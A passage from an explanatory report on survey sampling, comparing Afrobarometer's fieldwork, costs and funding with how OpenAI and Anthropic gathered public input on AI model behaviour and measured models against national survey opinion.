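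If more than 5 per cent of the rural areas need replacing, the partner must discard the rural sample and draw a new one. In the example country, this limit allows 6 replacements among 120 rural areas. The same percentage limit applies separately to urban areas. One reason for a limit is that many substitutions could tilt a sample towards people in safer and more accessible places, as researchers at LAPOP, a survey program in Latin America, warn.

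The limit works for scattered problems, such as a flooded road or a hostile official, but works badly when a whole region is unsafe. Suppose a tenth of the country's rural areas were too dangerous to visit. A sample of 120 would include about 12 of them, and if the draws were independent, a new sample would have 6 or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. A partner that kept redrawing until it met the limit would get a sample that missed most of the dangerous region, and its report would list few substitutions. Excluding the region beforehand and publishing its share of the population would be more honest.

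Partners can also interview extra people in places where a national sample would include very few. They have done this in the Tuareg regions of Mali, in Zanzibar and in north-eastern Kenya, and used weights to keep the national figures correct.

### Round 10 and the countries it lost

Round 10 ran from January 2024 to September 2025 and covered 38 countries, including Chad, Comoros and Guinea-Bissau for the first time. Afrobarometer (2024) had hoped for about 42. Four countries dropped out for different reasons:

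- **Niger:** The military government refused a permit. It had objected to questions about democracy. Afrobarometer often drops such questions under military rule so that it can still ask about the economy and public services, but in Niger it could not run the survey at all.
- **Ethiopia:** Widespread conflict made a nationally representative sample impossible.
- **Sudan:** War and unrest stopped the survey.
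- **Burkina Faso:** The national partner completed a survey, but so many people had fled their homes that the sample was skewed. Afrobarometer kept the results out of the merged data and treated the survey as a separate one.

In Burkina Faso, fighting had displaced people and left the census frame badly out of date. Weights could correct this only if someone knew where those people had gone.

In Ethiopia, Gallup made the opposite choice and surveyed the roughly 70 per cent of the population it could reach. Afrobarometer avoided publishing a national figure that omitted whole regions, but it has no Round 10 data from one of Africa's most populous countries. It did survey young people's concerns there by telephone in November 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. A developer would probably learn more from Gallup's approach, as long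 as it described the results as the views of that 70 per cent.

Before entering a country, Afrobarometer checks that people can answer freely, a usable census exists, teams can reach nearly everywhere at a reasonable cost, and a capable partner is available. According to its manual, these tests exclude the continent's most closed regimes. Afrobarometer has not yet surveyed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda or Eritrea, and it is waiting for conditions to improve in Egypt, Algeria and Burundi. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt and Ethiopia alone have nearly a quarter of Africa's people.

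Afrobarometer announced the start of Round 11 in July 2026, with fieldwork in Zimbabwe and Gabon. By the end of 2027 it aims to cover up to 40 countries, which it expects to represent almost 80 per cent of the continent's population. To reach that share, it must include some of the very populous countries that Round 10 missed. The new topics include financial inclusion, populism and Africa's place in international politics, but not AI.

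### A bank of phone numbers

COVID-19 interrupted Round 8 for about six months in 2020. When interviews resumed that October, interviewers began asking respondents whether they would share a phone number for later surveys. The network has since built a bank of numbers from people who agreed. It used numbers from Round 8 for telephone surveys in Benin and the Gambia, and tried random-digit dialling in Namibia.

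The bank has an advantage over random-digit dialling because Afrobarometer has already interviewed the people who have no phone or decline to share their number, so it can estimate how much their absence would distort a telephone follow-up. Suppose 900 of 1,200 respondents share a number, and 60 per cent of them hold some opinion, compared with 40 per cent of the other 300. The figure for the whole sample is 55 per cent, so a follow-up that reached all 900 would overstate it by 5 points. Researchers can work this out for any question in the original interview, but for a new question they have to assume that the gap is similar to that on related questions.

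People also change their phone numbers or don't answer, so a bank of respondents' numbers becomes less useful over time. Over a few months, though, few respondents may be lost. In South Africa, Afrobarometer interviewed a panel by telephone before and after the May 2024 election and reached 90 per cent of the original respondents the second time. A developer could use such a bank to ask about a new kind of model behaviour without waiting for the next survey round, provided the respondents had agreed to that use of their numbers.

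Telephone interviews still require interviewers. Dulani, Afrobarometer's director of surveys, notes that many respondents read little or not at all, which rules out questionnaires that people fill in themselves, online or on paper. These respondents also could not compare two long chatbot answers, as participants in OpenAI's exercise did, unless someone read the answers aloud or shortened them. Many respondents also find rating scales difficult.

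### What an interview costs

Afrobarometer publishes audited accounts, which allow a better estimate of costs than the guesses possible for Gallup and Pew. The accounts list spending on face-to-face data collection separately for samples of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,400 people. These lines come to US$2,446,819 in 2024 and US$1,495,604 in 2025, or US$3,942,423 altogether. Round 10 produced 50,961 interviews in 38 countries, according to Afrobarometer's *Most Africans continue to experience economic hardship despite signs of recovery*. Dividing the totals for the two years by those numbers gives:

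| Spending, 2024 and 2025 | Total | Per country | Per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face data collection | US$3.94 million | US$104,000 | US$77 |
| All survey expenses, including staff and telephone surveys | US$10.34 million | US$272,000 | US$203 |
| All spending | US$16.59 million | US$437,000 | US$325 |

The US$77 per interview is close to the cost of South Africa's World Values Survey, which was just under US$70 per interview. Interviewers earn at least US$25 a day. If a team of four completes one area a day, their wages come to at least US$12.50 per interview, so most of the US$77 presumably pays for supervisors, vehicles, accommodation, training and translation.

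These averages are approximate. The face-to-face lines may include extra surveys, such as those in Burkina Faso and Uganda, whose interviews are not in the 50,961. If so, the actual cost per interview would be lower. Some Round 10 costs may also fall in other years. Partners receive their first payment before fieldwork and their last after presenting the results, and partners in only 30 of the 38 countries had finished presenting by the end of 2025. If the other eight partners were each still owed 20 per cent of an average contract, the cost would rise by about US$3 per interview.

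Besides surveys, total spending includes training for journalists and young researchers, conferences, publications, rent and consultants. It excludes about US$806,000 for property still in progress, apparently the new headquarters in Accra, because the accounts record this as an asset.

The higher figures still matter to anyone who wants to copy the model. The US$77 buys an interview from a network that already has trained partners, a tested manual and staff to check the data. A developer that built its own network would have to pay for those too.

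### Who replaced the American money

Afrobarometer gives its data away and depends almost entirely on grants. In 2024, its second-largest funder was the US Institute of Peace, which Congress created and funds. The institute's contribution fell from US$1,764,258 to US$81,294 in a year. There is no reason listed in the accounts, but the Trump administration moved to dismantle the institute in early 2025. Support from the Mastercard Foundation and from USAID, the American aid agency, fell to zero.

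| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Institute of Peace | US$1,764,000 | US$81,000 |
| Mastercard Foundation | US$709,000 | None |
| Sida, Sweden's aid agency | US$2,061,000 | US$2,515,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | US$1,330,000 | US$1,360,000 |
| Foundation to Promote Open Society | US$1,000,000 | US$1,000,000 |
| Ford Foundation | None | US$500,000 |
| World Bank Group | US$195,000 | US$500,000 |
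| Rockefeller Foundation | None | US$250,000 |
| All grants and donations | US$8,168,000 | US$7,427,000 |

The Ford Foundation, Sida, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation together gave about US$1.5 million more than in 2024, which nearly made up for the loss of the US Institute of Peace's money. Smaller increases came from the German agency GIZ and several others. But these increases did not cover all the losses, and total grants fell by 9 per cent. Some of the new money was also for different work. Rockefeller's grant supported meetings about international cooperation and would not pay for interviews in Mozambique.

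The network had lost government funders before. Dulani reported in early 2024 that British and Canadian aid agencies, formerly among its core donors, could no longer fund work on democracy and governance. As others have left, Sweden's share of all grants has risen, from 25 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. A change in Swedish policy could therefore do more damage than the change in US policy.

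Afrobarometer finished Round 10 despite the cuts, partly because most of the fieldwork had taken place in 2024. It spent about US$528,000 more than it received in 2025, after a deficit of US$446,000 the year before, but still had US$4.5 million in accumulated funds. It has also set up a resilience fund. The end of USAID's support affected some national partners more immediately, as their other work depended on American aid.

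## How AI developers have chosen whom to ask

The survey programs start with the residents of a country and then look for a list or map that covers them, whereas AI developers have mostly started with people they could already reach online. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have run four large exercises since 2023. One used the public's answers to train an experimental model, and another led OpenAI to edit its rules. The other two asked people what they hope for and fear from AI, which is less directly about how a model should behave.

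### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* came out of a 2023 trial by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. The trial's target population was American adults. PureSpectrum, a company that sells access to online survey respondents, supplied 1,002 people who matched that population on age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the sample representative, meaning only that it matched on those four characteristics. PureSpectrum's tools did not allow the team to balance the sample by race.

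The team also turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. Pilots without this filter had produced poor data, even when the researchers tried to explain the subject first. They assumed the filter would do little harm because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but 42 per cent had not. If the filter removed that same share of people, and their answers to a question differed from everyone else's by 10 percentage points, the result would be off by 4.2 points. The team recommends more teaching and more time to deliberate for communities that have seen little of AI.

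Participants used Polis, a deliberation platform, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127, and moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything training could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

The team then had to decide which statements had enough support. It did not simply count votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was

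share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree.

Suppose group A has 900 members, 95 per cent of whom agree with a statement, and group B has 100 members, half of whom agree. Overall support is 90.5 per cent, but the score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), so the statement would fall short of the 0.723 cut-off. This gives a small group something close to a veto, which it would not have under an ordinary national percentage. But the score protects only groups with members in the sample, and people who had never heard of generative AI were not in it.

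The team chose the cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. It expected training to go more smoothly if the two were of similar length.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

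No later exercise connects public votes to a model's behaviour as directly as this one. Even so, the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution, and they describe their sample as small and not globally representative.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI tried to reach more countries with about the same number of people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it released a new version of its rules in February 2025, and it wanted much broader public input in future. The survey it reported that August also had about 1,000 participants.

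They lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. OpenAI published statistics on their backgrounds, but its account gives no sampling frame or selection probabilities and does not mention weighting. About a third lived in the United States, which left an average of about 37 people in each of the other countries. Even if OpenAI had picked those 37 at random, the margin of error for a country would be 16 percentage points, so the survey could not reliably compare Kenya with Japan.

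Participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. In India or Mexico, people who can compare four chatbot answers in English are likely to be richer and better educated than most people there. Pew's interviewers in India worked in 12 languages. OpenAI's appendix also lists many countries, including China, Iran and Syria, apparently as places participants came from. Someone who has left Iran may see political speech very differently from someone who stayed.

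OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other criteria biased the sample. It also warns that the pool was small relative to the world's population, but the small number of people who judged each prompt is a more serious limit. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released the data, reports that each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and that an average of 16.7 people reviewed each prompt. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 24 percentage points. OpenAI pooled the prompts that concern the same principle, but the result for any single prompt is little better than anecdotal evidence.

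### How rankings became rules

OpenAI wrote prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, based on 12 parts of its Model Spec, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants, who never read the Model Spec itself, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated the answers to reflect different opinions.

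OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by building the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that was given the rules and ranked the same four answers. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50 per cent agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

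This does not amount to 80 per cent approval of the Model Spec. As OpenAI points out, the model behind the ranker had already been trained on human preferences, so it may rank answers as people do even where the rules are too vague to settle the matter. A different model might interpret the same rules differently.

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept whatever made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, which was that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher can't read every response to a much larger survey.

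The proposals then went to internal review. Anyone at OpenAI can suggest a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Participants had no vote on the proposals, and OpenAI did not check with them whether it had understood their views correctly.

One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the results, gives the old and new wording. The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content for a broad audience and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording, which appears in the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), makes the rule clearer without changing much of what the model may do.

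The same summary lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, and many wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI turned down the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It put off the second until it had better safeguards, and the October edition still restricts both.

Both restrictions are hard rules, which users and developers cannot override. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to such rules, so public input had the least influence on them.

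Another edit may come from the survey. The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model not to encourage self-harm and to point people towards help. By October, OpenAI had extended this to cases where the user never mentions suicide but the context suggests a serious risk, such as someone who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope. That matches what the researcher found in the responses. However, OpenAI also expanded the rule to cover delusions and mania, so it probably had other reasons to revise it as well.

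### What the CoVal data preserve

In January 2026, OpenAI released the participants' reasons as a dataset called CoVal. Each participant had ranked the answers to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

Hitzig and colleagues published the data in two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and, by their own account, often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

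The core version can lose criteria that are in the full version. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should explain the Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary. The core version has neither, and its criteria are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Few of the English readers who rated this prompt are likely to have lived in rural Senegal, so the core criteria mostly reflect how outsiders would like the model to discuss it.

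The scoring rule for the full version also gives individuals a surprising amount of influence. If an answer meets a criterion, that criterion contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^¼

to its score, before an adjustment for the highest score possible. Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so a single enthusiast who gives it 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, exactly as much. Hitzig and colleagues say that there may be better ways to combine the ratings, and they released the raw data partly so that others could try.

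They also tested whether the scores predict what people prefer. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, ordering about 75 per cent of pairs correctly. A developer could therefore use the scores to estimate what a group like this prefers on average, but they don't predict any one person's preferences well.

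The new participants' results suggest that the criteria reflect more than the quirks of the people who wrote them. Because this study was also conducted online, it does not show that the criteria would suit people who are offline. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a way to study disagreement and do not claim to represent what everyone wants.

### A week of interviews with Claude users

In December 2025, Anthropic instead invited its own users to be interviewed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 of them, from 159 countries and in 70 languages, within one week. A version of Claude asked everyone a fixed set of questions and then followed up on their answers. Anthropic had first tried this AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

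The company wanted to hear what "AI going well" would mean to people who already had experience with AI. It also wanted the detail of long interviews without the usual limit on how many people could be interviewed. A human interviewer completing four interviews a day would need about 55 years to match the study's total.

The sampling frame was everyone with a Claude.ai account. Anthropic offers the interviewer on its free and individual paid plans but not on Claude for Work or through its API, so the sample excluded people who use Claude only at work or inside another company's app.

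Anthropic's list of account holders is in one respect a better sampling frame than an opt-in panel. The list is complete and Anthropic invited everyone on it, so each person had the same chance of an invitation. Nobody knows how the people who accepted differ from those who didn't. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate. People also had only a week to respond, which probably favoured those who use Claude often.

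The interviews were concentrated in rich countries. Anthropic gives rounded numbers by region:

| Region | Interviews | Share of all interviews | Without a positive view of AI overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% | 34.5% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 19% | 35.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 12% | 34.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% | 26.3% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% | 30.8% |
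| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 2% | 24.2% |

About a quarter of the world's people live in South Asia and roughly a seventh in sub-Saharan Africa. Afrobarometer conducted 25 times as many interviews in its last round as Anthropic did in sub-Saharan Africa.

Anthropic's headline finding is that 67 per cent of interviewees had a positive view of AI. Averaging the regions by their number of interviews gives the same figure, so Anthropic evidently did not weight them by population. Weighting by population would raise the figure only to about 70 per cent, so the imbalance between regions makes little difference to this result. The imbalance within each region could matter much more, because people in Nigeria or India who have a Claude account are probably unlike most Nigerians or Indians.

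This also makes it hard to compare regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18 per cent of interviewees had no concerns about AI, compared with 8 per cent in North America. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to get ahead and may have seen less of its effect on jobs. It also says its users are likely to be early adopters. Where fewer people use Claude, those who do may be less typical of their region, so part of the difference may come from who uses Claude.

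Claude's use of 70 languages is an advance over ordinary surveys, which often leave out people who speak only a less common language. An AI interviewer can switch languages at almost no extra cost, but respondents still need an account and an internet connection.

The interviewer may have affected the answers, though. People were discussing AI with the AI product they had chosen to use, which might have made some of them more polite and others more candid than they would be with a person. The interview also asked about hopes before concerns. Anthropic acknowledges that the results may be skewed towards the positive because of this order and because interviewees had already found Claude worth using.

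Most questions concerned people's lives rather than the model's rules. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and the most common wish, at 19 per cent, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Two of the concerns relate directly to the model's defaults. About 12 per cent of people worried that AI is too restricted, and 11 per cent that it is too agreeable and fails to push back. A developer can learn from this that both complaints are common among users, but not how many people would want a particular request refused, because the interviewer did not ask about this.

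Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it did not name any change to Claude's training or rules in the announcement. It did plan a further study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the answers of people who take part more than once. It could also compare interviewees' usage with that of everyone it invited, to check how far heavy users dominate the results.

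### Anthropic's survey of Americans

Anthropic Public Record is Anthropic's attempt to reach people who do not use AI. In the first wave, 51,993 Americans answered an online survey in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic describes the survey as nationally representative and as the first time it has spoken to the general public. Its staff had helped run the 2023 trial with 1,002 Americans, but that trial screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

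The polling company YouGov drew the survey's respondents from its online panel of volunteers, so they were not a probability sample. YouGov set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race, then weighted the results to match census figures on the same characteristics. Pew's objections to opt-in panels therefore apply here too.

The methodology defines the target population as internet users aged 16 or over, but the weights match the sample to all residents of that age. This mismatch matters little in the United States, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere, and Anthropic plans to expand the survey abroad.

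The sample is very large because Anthropic wanted results for each state. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in the least populous ones. It got 1,902 in New York but only 232 in Alaska, where the target was 1,000, evidently because even a panel as large as YouGov's has too few volunteers in states with small populations.

Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. For a simple random sample of this size it would be 0.4, so Anthropic seems to have allowed for the loss of precision from weighting. A margin of 0.6 implies an effective sample size of about 27,000, roughly half the number of interviews. Much of the loss presumably comes from interviewing so many people in small states and then giving their answers less weight. The margin does not cover errors from relying on volunteers.

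The question format probably affected how much careless respondents could distort the results. Respondents had to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17, so nobody could say yes to everything. When asked about fears, they could flag as many of 20 harms as they liked, so habitual yes-sayers of the kind Pew found in opt-in panels could inflate the count for every harm.

The most common hope was curing diseases, which 48 per cent of people put in their top three, and the most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent. When asked what would ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent chose legal liability for AI companies and 44 per cent chose putting safety ahead of growth. Fifteen per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20 per cent) or independent experts (43 per cent). These results could help a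 government write a law, but they are of little use for deciding how a model should answer a question about suicide or an election.

Anthropic does not report any change to Claude as a result of the survey. It lists some of its own policy proposals as "relevant to these findings", such as mandatory independent safety testing, but does not say that the survey prompted them. It plans to repeat the survey regularly and treats the first wave as a baseline. A panel like this may be most useful when repeated, provided similar kinds of people volunteer each time.

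The Collective Intelligence Project already asks people in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues, a recurring series of online surveys with about 1,000 participants each. If a round covered 50 countries evenly, it would have 20 people in each, and the margin of error for a country would be 22 percentage points even with random selection. A sample like that can reveal arguments that a developer in San Francisco would not have thought of, but it cannot establish what Kenyans think. The surveys also exclude people who are offline.

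### Users and publics

No single sample could have served all these purposes, and the developers were open about many of the limits. The trouble starts when somebody quotes the results as the views of "people" or "the world". The samples support narrower claims:

| Exercise | Where participants came from | Who was left out | Whose views the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | Online respondents in the United States | Anyone unfamiliar with generative AI | American panel members who knew something about AI |
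| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 recruits in 19 countries | People who could not read English | The participants, but not any country |
| Anthropic's interviews | Holders of Claude.ai accounts | Non-users, former users, people with only a work account | Claude users who were willing to talk |
| Anthropic Public Record | YouGov's American panel | People who are offline or under 16 | The American public, if the weights correct for volunteering |

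Anthropic's survey of Americans helps show how much the choice of respondents matters, because it put the same questions to people who use AI heavily and people who don't. It found that 54 per cent of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of people who do not use AI and 64 per cent overall. The share who fear that people will stop thinking for themselves is 46 per cent among daily users at work, 62 per cent among those who never use AI at work, and 56 per cent overall. A developer that surveyed only daily users at work would underestimate the share of Americans with each fear by 10 percentage points.

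On other questions, the gap between AI users and the public almost disappears. About 6 per cent of Americans use AI every day both at work and at home, and 74 per cent of this group want the government to be involved in AI, against 71 per cent of the public. But they trust AI companies more than the public does and are less keen to slow development. A developer therefore has to ask both groups the same question at least once to find out whether users' answers are a good guide to the public's.

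Patterns among users can be misleading too. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs. In the survey of the American public, daily users were less worried than everyone else. Both findings can be true, since the first compares users only with each other, but a developer who had only that finding would probably expect daily users to be more worried than the rest of the public.

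There is still a good case for asking users. They know the product and its default behavior, and many have run into problems that non-users could only imagine. Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's interviews mentioned experiencing AI failures first-hand. People who have never used a chatbot can offer little useful opinion on how long its answers should be or how often it should ask what the user meant.

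But a survey of current users is biased towards whatever the model already does, because people who dislike its behaviour are more likely to have left. Suppose 40 per cent of users object to a model's refusal of a certain kind of request, and half of them leave over it while everyone else stays. Objectors now make up 25 per cent of users, and a survey of account holders would show a comfortable majority for the refusal. The same bias arises when people leave because the model is willing to do something they object to.

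A model's defaults also affect people other than the user. When someone asks a model for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to change how he votes, the user may be happy with the result, but the letter harms the neighbour. For rules about such requests, the target population should be a general public rather than only the model's users.

Developers that sample the public also need to ask questions that don't treat respondents as users. OpenAI's participants did not have to be ChatGPT customers, but they compared answers to a single request, much as the person who made the request would. Many favoured tailored political content. OpenAI concedes that it did not ask them to consider wider effects, such as what would happen if campaigns sent tailored messages to millions of voters. They might have answered differently if OpenAI had also asked whether they would want to receive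 such messages.

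## Using existing survey data and buying questions on running surveys

The survey programs have already interviewed many of the people whom OpenAI and Anthropic missed, including those who are offline or have never heard of AI. A developer can compare its model with the answers these programs have published, or pay a program to add a few questions to its next poll.

### Comparing a model with a country

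Much of the first approach relies on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built by researchers at Anthropic. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) introduced the dataset, which contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The researchers put each question to a language model in the survey's own words, recorded the probability it gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with the share of people in each country who had chosen each answer.

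Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. Call the model's probabilities *P*, the country's shares *Q* and the average of the two *A*. The distance is

√(H(*A*) − (H(*P*) + H(*Q*))/2),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

H(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

The distance is 0 if the two sets of figures are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. A country's overall score is the average similarity across the questions its respondents answered.

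One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the entropies are 0.103 for the model, 0.978 for the United States and 0.747 for the average of the two. The distance is then √(0.747 − 0.540), or about 0.45, and the similarity is 0.55. The same calculation for three countries gives:

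| Country | Chose a strong economy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The American score is low even though the model and most Americans chose democracy, because the model almost never gave the other answer. A model that disagrees with the majority can even score higher than one that agrees. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.51, while one that gives it only 40% of the time scores 0.83.

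Durmus and colleagues tested one model, which had learned mostly from English text and from feedback by North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes produced a caricature. When answering as a Russian, the model assigned a 74 per cent probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians held that view, the same share as in the United States. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

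### Testing and training newer models

Other researchers have since found a similar pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which models agreed most with people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and least with people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4's survey answers with its advice. The model answered 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly, and also responded to a version of each question rewritten as a request for help. For example, it rated how justifiable homosexuality is, and separately advised a parent from a traditional family whose son had just come out as gay.

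Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28), and the United States ranked 14th (0.77). In the requests for advice, adding that the user was writing from Nigeria, Japan or one of ten other countries changed Claude's tone but not its position.

Pourdavood also found that most of Claude's answers lay outside the range of national averages for the countries surveyed. An answer outside that range can still be common among individuals. If half of Swedes rate something 10 and the other half rate it 6, the average is 8, so a model that always answers 10 is more extreme than the Swedish average but agrees with half of Swedes. Claude was similarly consistent, giving the same response all five times on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer.

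Some researchers use survey answers to train models as well as to test them. *CultureLLM* (2024) uses World Values Survey answers as seed data to adapt models to different cultures, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tries to reduce that misalignment with targeted fine-tuning. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tests ways to bring a model's predicted answers closer to people's real answers. Its 92 questions include 14 from a survey about science and health that Gallup ran for the Wellcome Trust, a British charity.

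A model can match the percentage of a country's people who give each answer to every survey question and still misrepresent those people, so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) proposes looking at more than one question at a time. Suppose half of a country is religious and the same half opposes divorce. A model that treated the two views as unrelated would get both percentages right, but a quarter of the citizens it simulated would be religious people who accept divorce, when the country has none.

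Gaps in the surveys also carry over into the tests. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries and seven languages. Canada is the only country it uses for French, although more French speakers live in Africa. Wave 7 did not survey any French-speaking country south of the Sahara, so there were no African answers in French to use. Egypt's score in such a test cannot reflect opinion on homosexuality, because the Egyptian survey team dropped that question.

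Most of the original data are free, but reuse has legal limits. According to the *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, the dataset has a non-commercial licence, so a developer other than Anthropic would probably need permission to train a product on it.

### What agreement with a country leaves open

A model that matched a country's survey answers perfectly still might not behave as people there want, because the surveys asked about people's own values, not about how a model should treat its users. A Nigerian who believes divorce is never justifiable may still want a model to explain divorce law accurately. An American who supports abortion rights may not want a chatbot to argue for those rights.

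A developer with survey percentages also has to choose one rule as the model's default, or decide when users may change it. If 60 per cent of people want a model to refuse some request, a model that matched that percentage would refuse at random six times out of ten, which no respondent asked for.

Sometimes a developer should not want a model's answers to match survey answers. One Pew question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. If a model adopted the majority view in a country where most people say yes, it could treat women unfairly when sorting job applications. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) therefore considers human rights as well as closeness to World Values Survey answers, and it points out that the survey captures a country's mainstream views rather than the full range. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

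The measurements are fragile. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites research in which models' political answers changed when researchers reworded a question or reordered the options. Survey results are also on the web, so a model that answers well "as a Kenyan" may simply have learned the published figures.

Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. Durmus and colleagues wanted to measure which views a model over- or under-represents, and they explicitly left open how far a model should reflect any country's views. They chose the surveys as a well-researched starting point and warned that questions written for people may not be valid measures of a model. Pourdavood used requests for advice, which partly addresses the complaint that survey questions are artificial. Claude Sonnet 4 rated its own advice, which is a weakness, but a person who checked 40 replies gave almost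 the same ratings.

A model's advice also reflects positions, whether or not its developer has consulted anyone, and those positions are much closer to German than to Pakistani opinion. A developer could use comparisons like these to find subjects on which its model's positions are far from the opinions of a large population, and then ask those people how they want the model to behave.

### Adding questions to a running poll

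A developer can put questions to people directly by paying for a question module, a block of questions that a polling organisation adds to interviews it already planned to hold.

The World Bank's Global Findex, a database on how people save, borrow and pay, is one of the largest modules on the Gallup World Poll. For the 2021 round, Gallup interviewed almost 128,000 people in 123 economies that hold 91 per cent of the world's population, according to the database's *Survey Methodology*. The World Bank did not have to build a network of interviewers, but Gallup's problems that year affected the Findex too. Because of the pandemic, Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 67 economies where it had done so in person in 2017. Telephone surveys were not workable in another 17, including Mexico and Vietnam, so the World Bank had to wait for interviews there in 2022 and publish the results in 2023.

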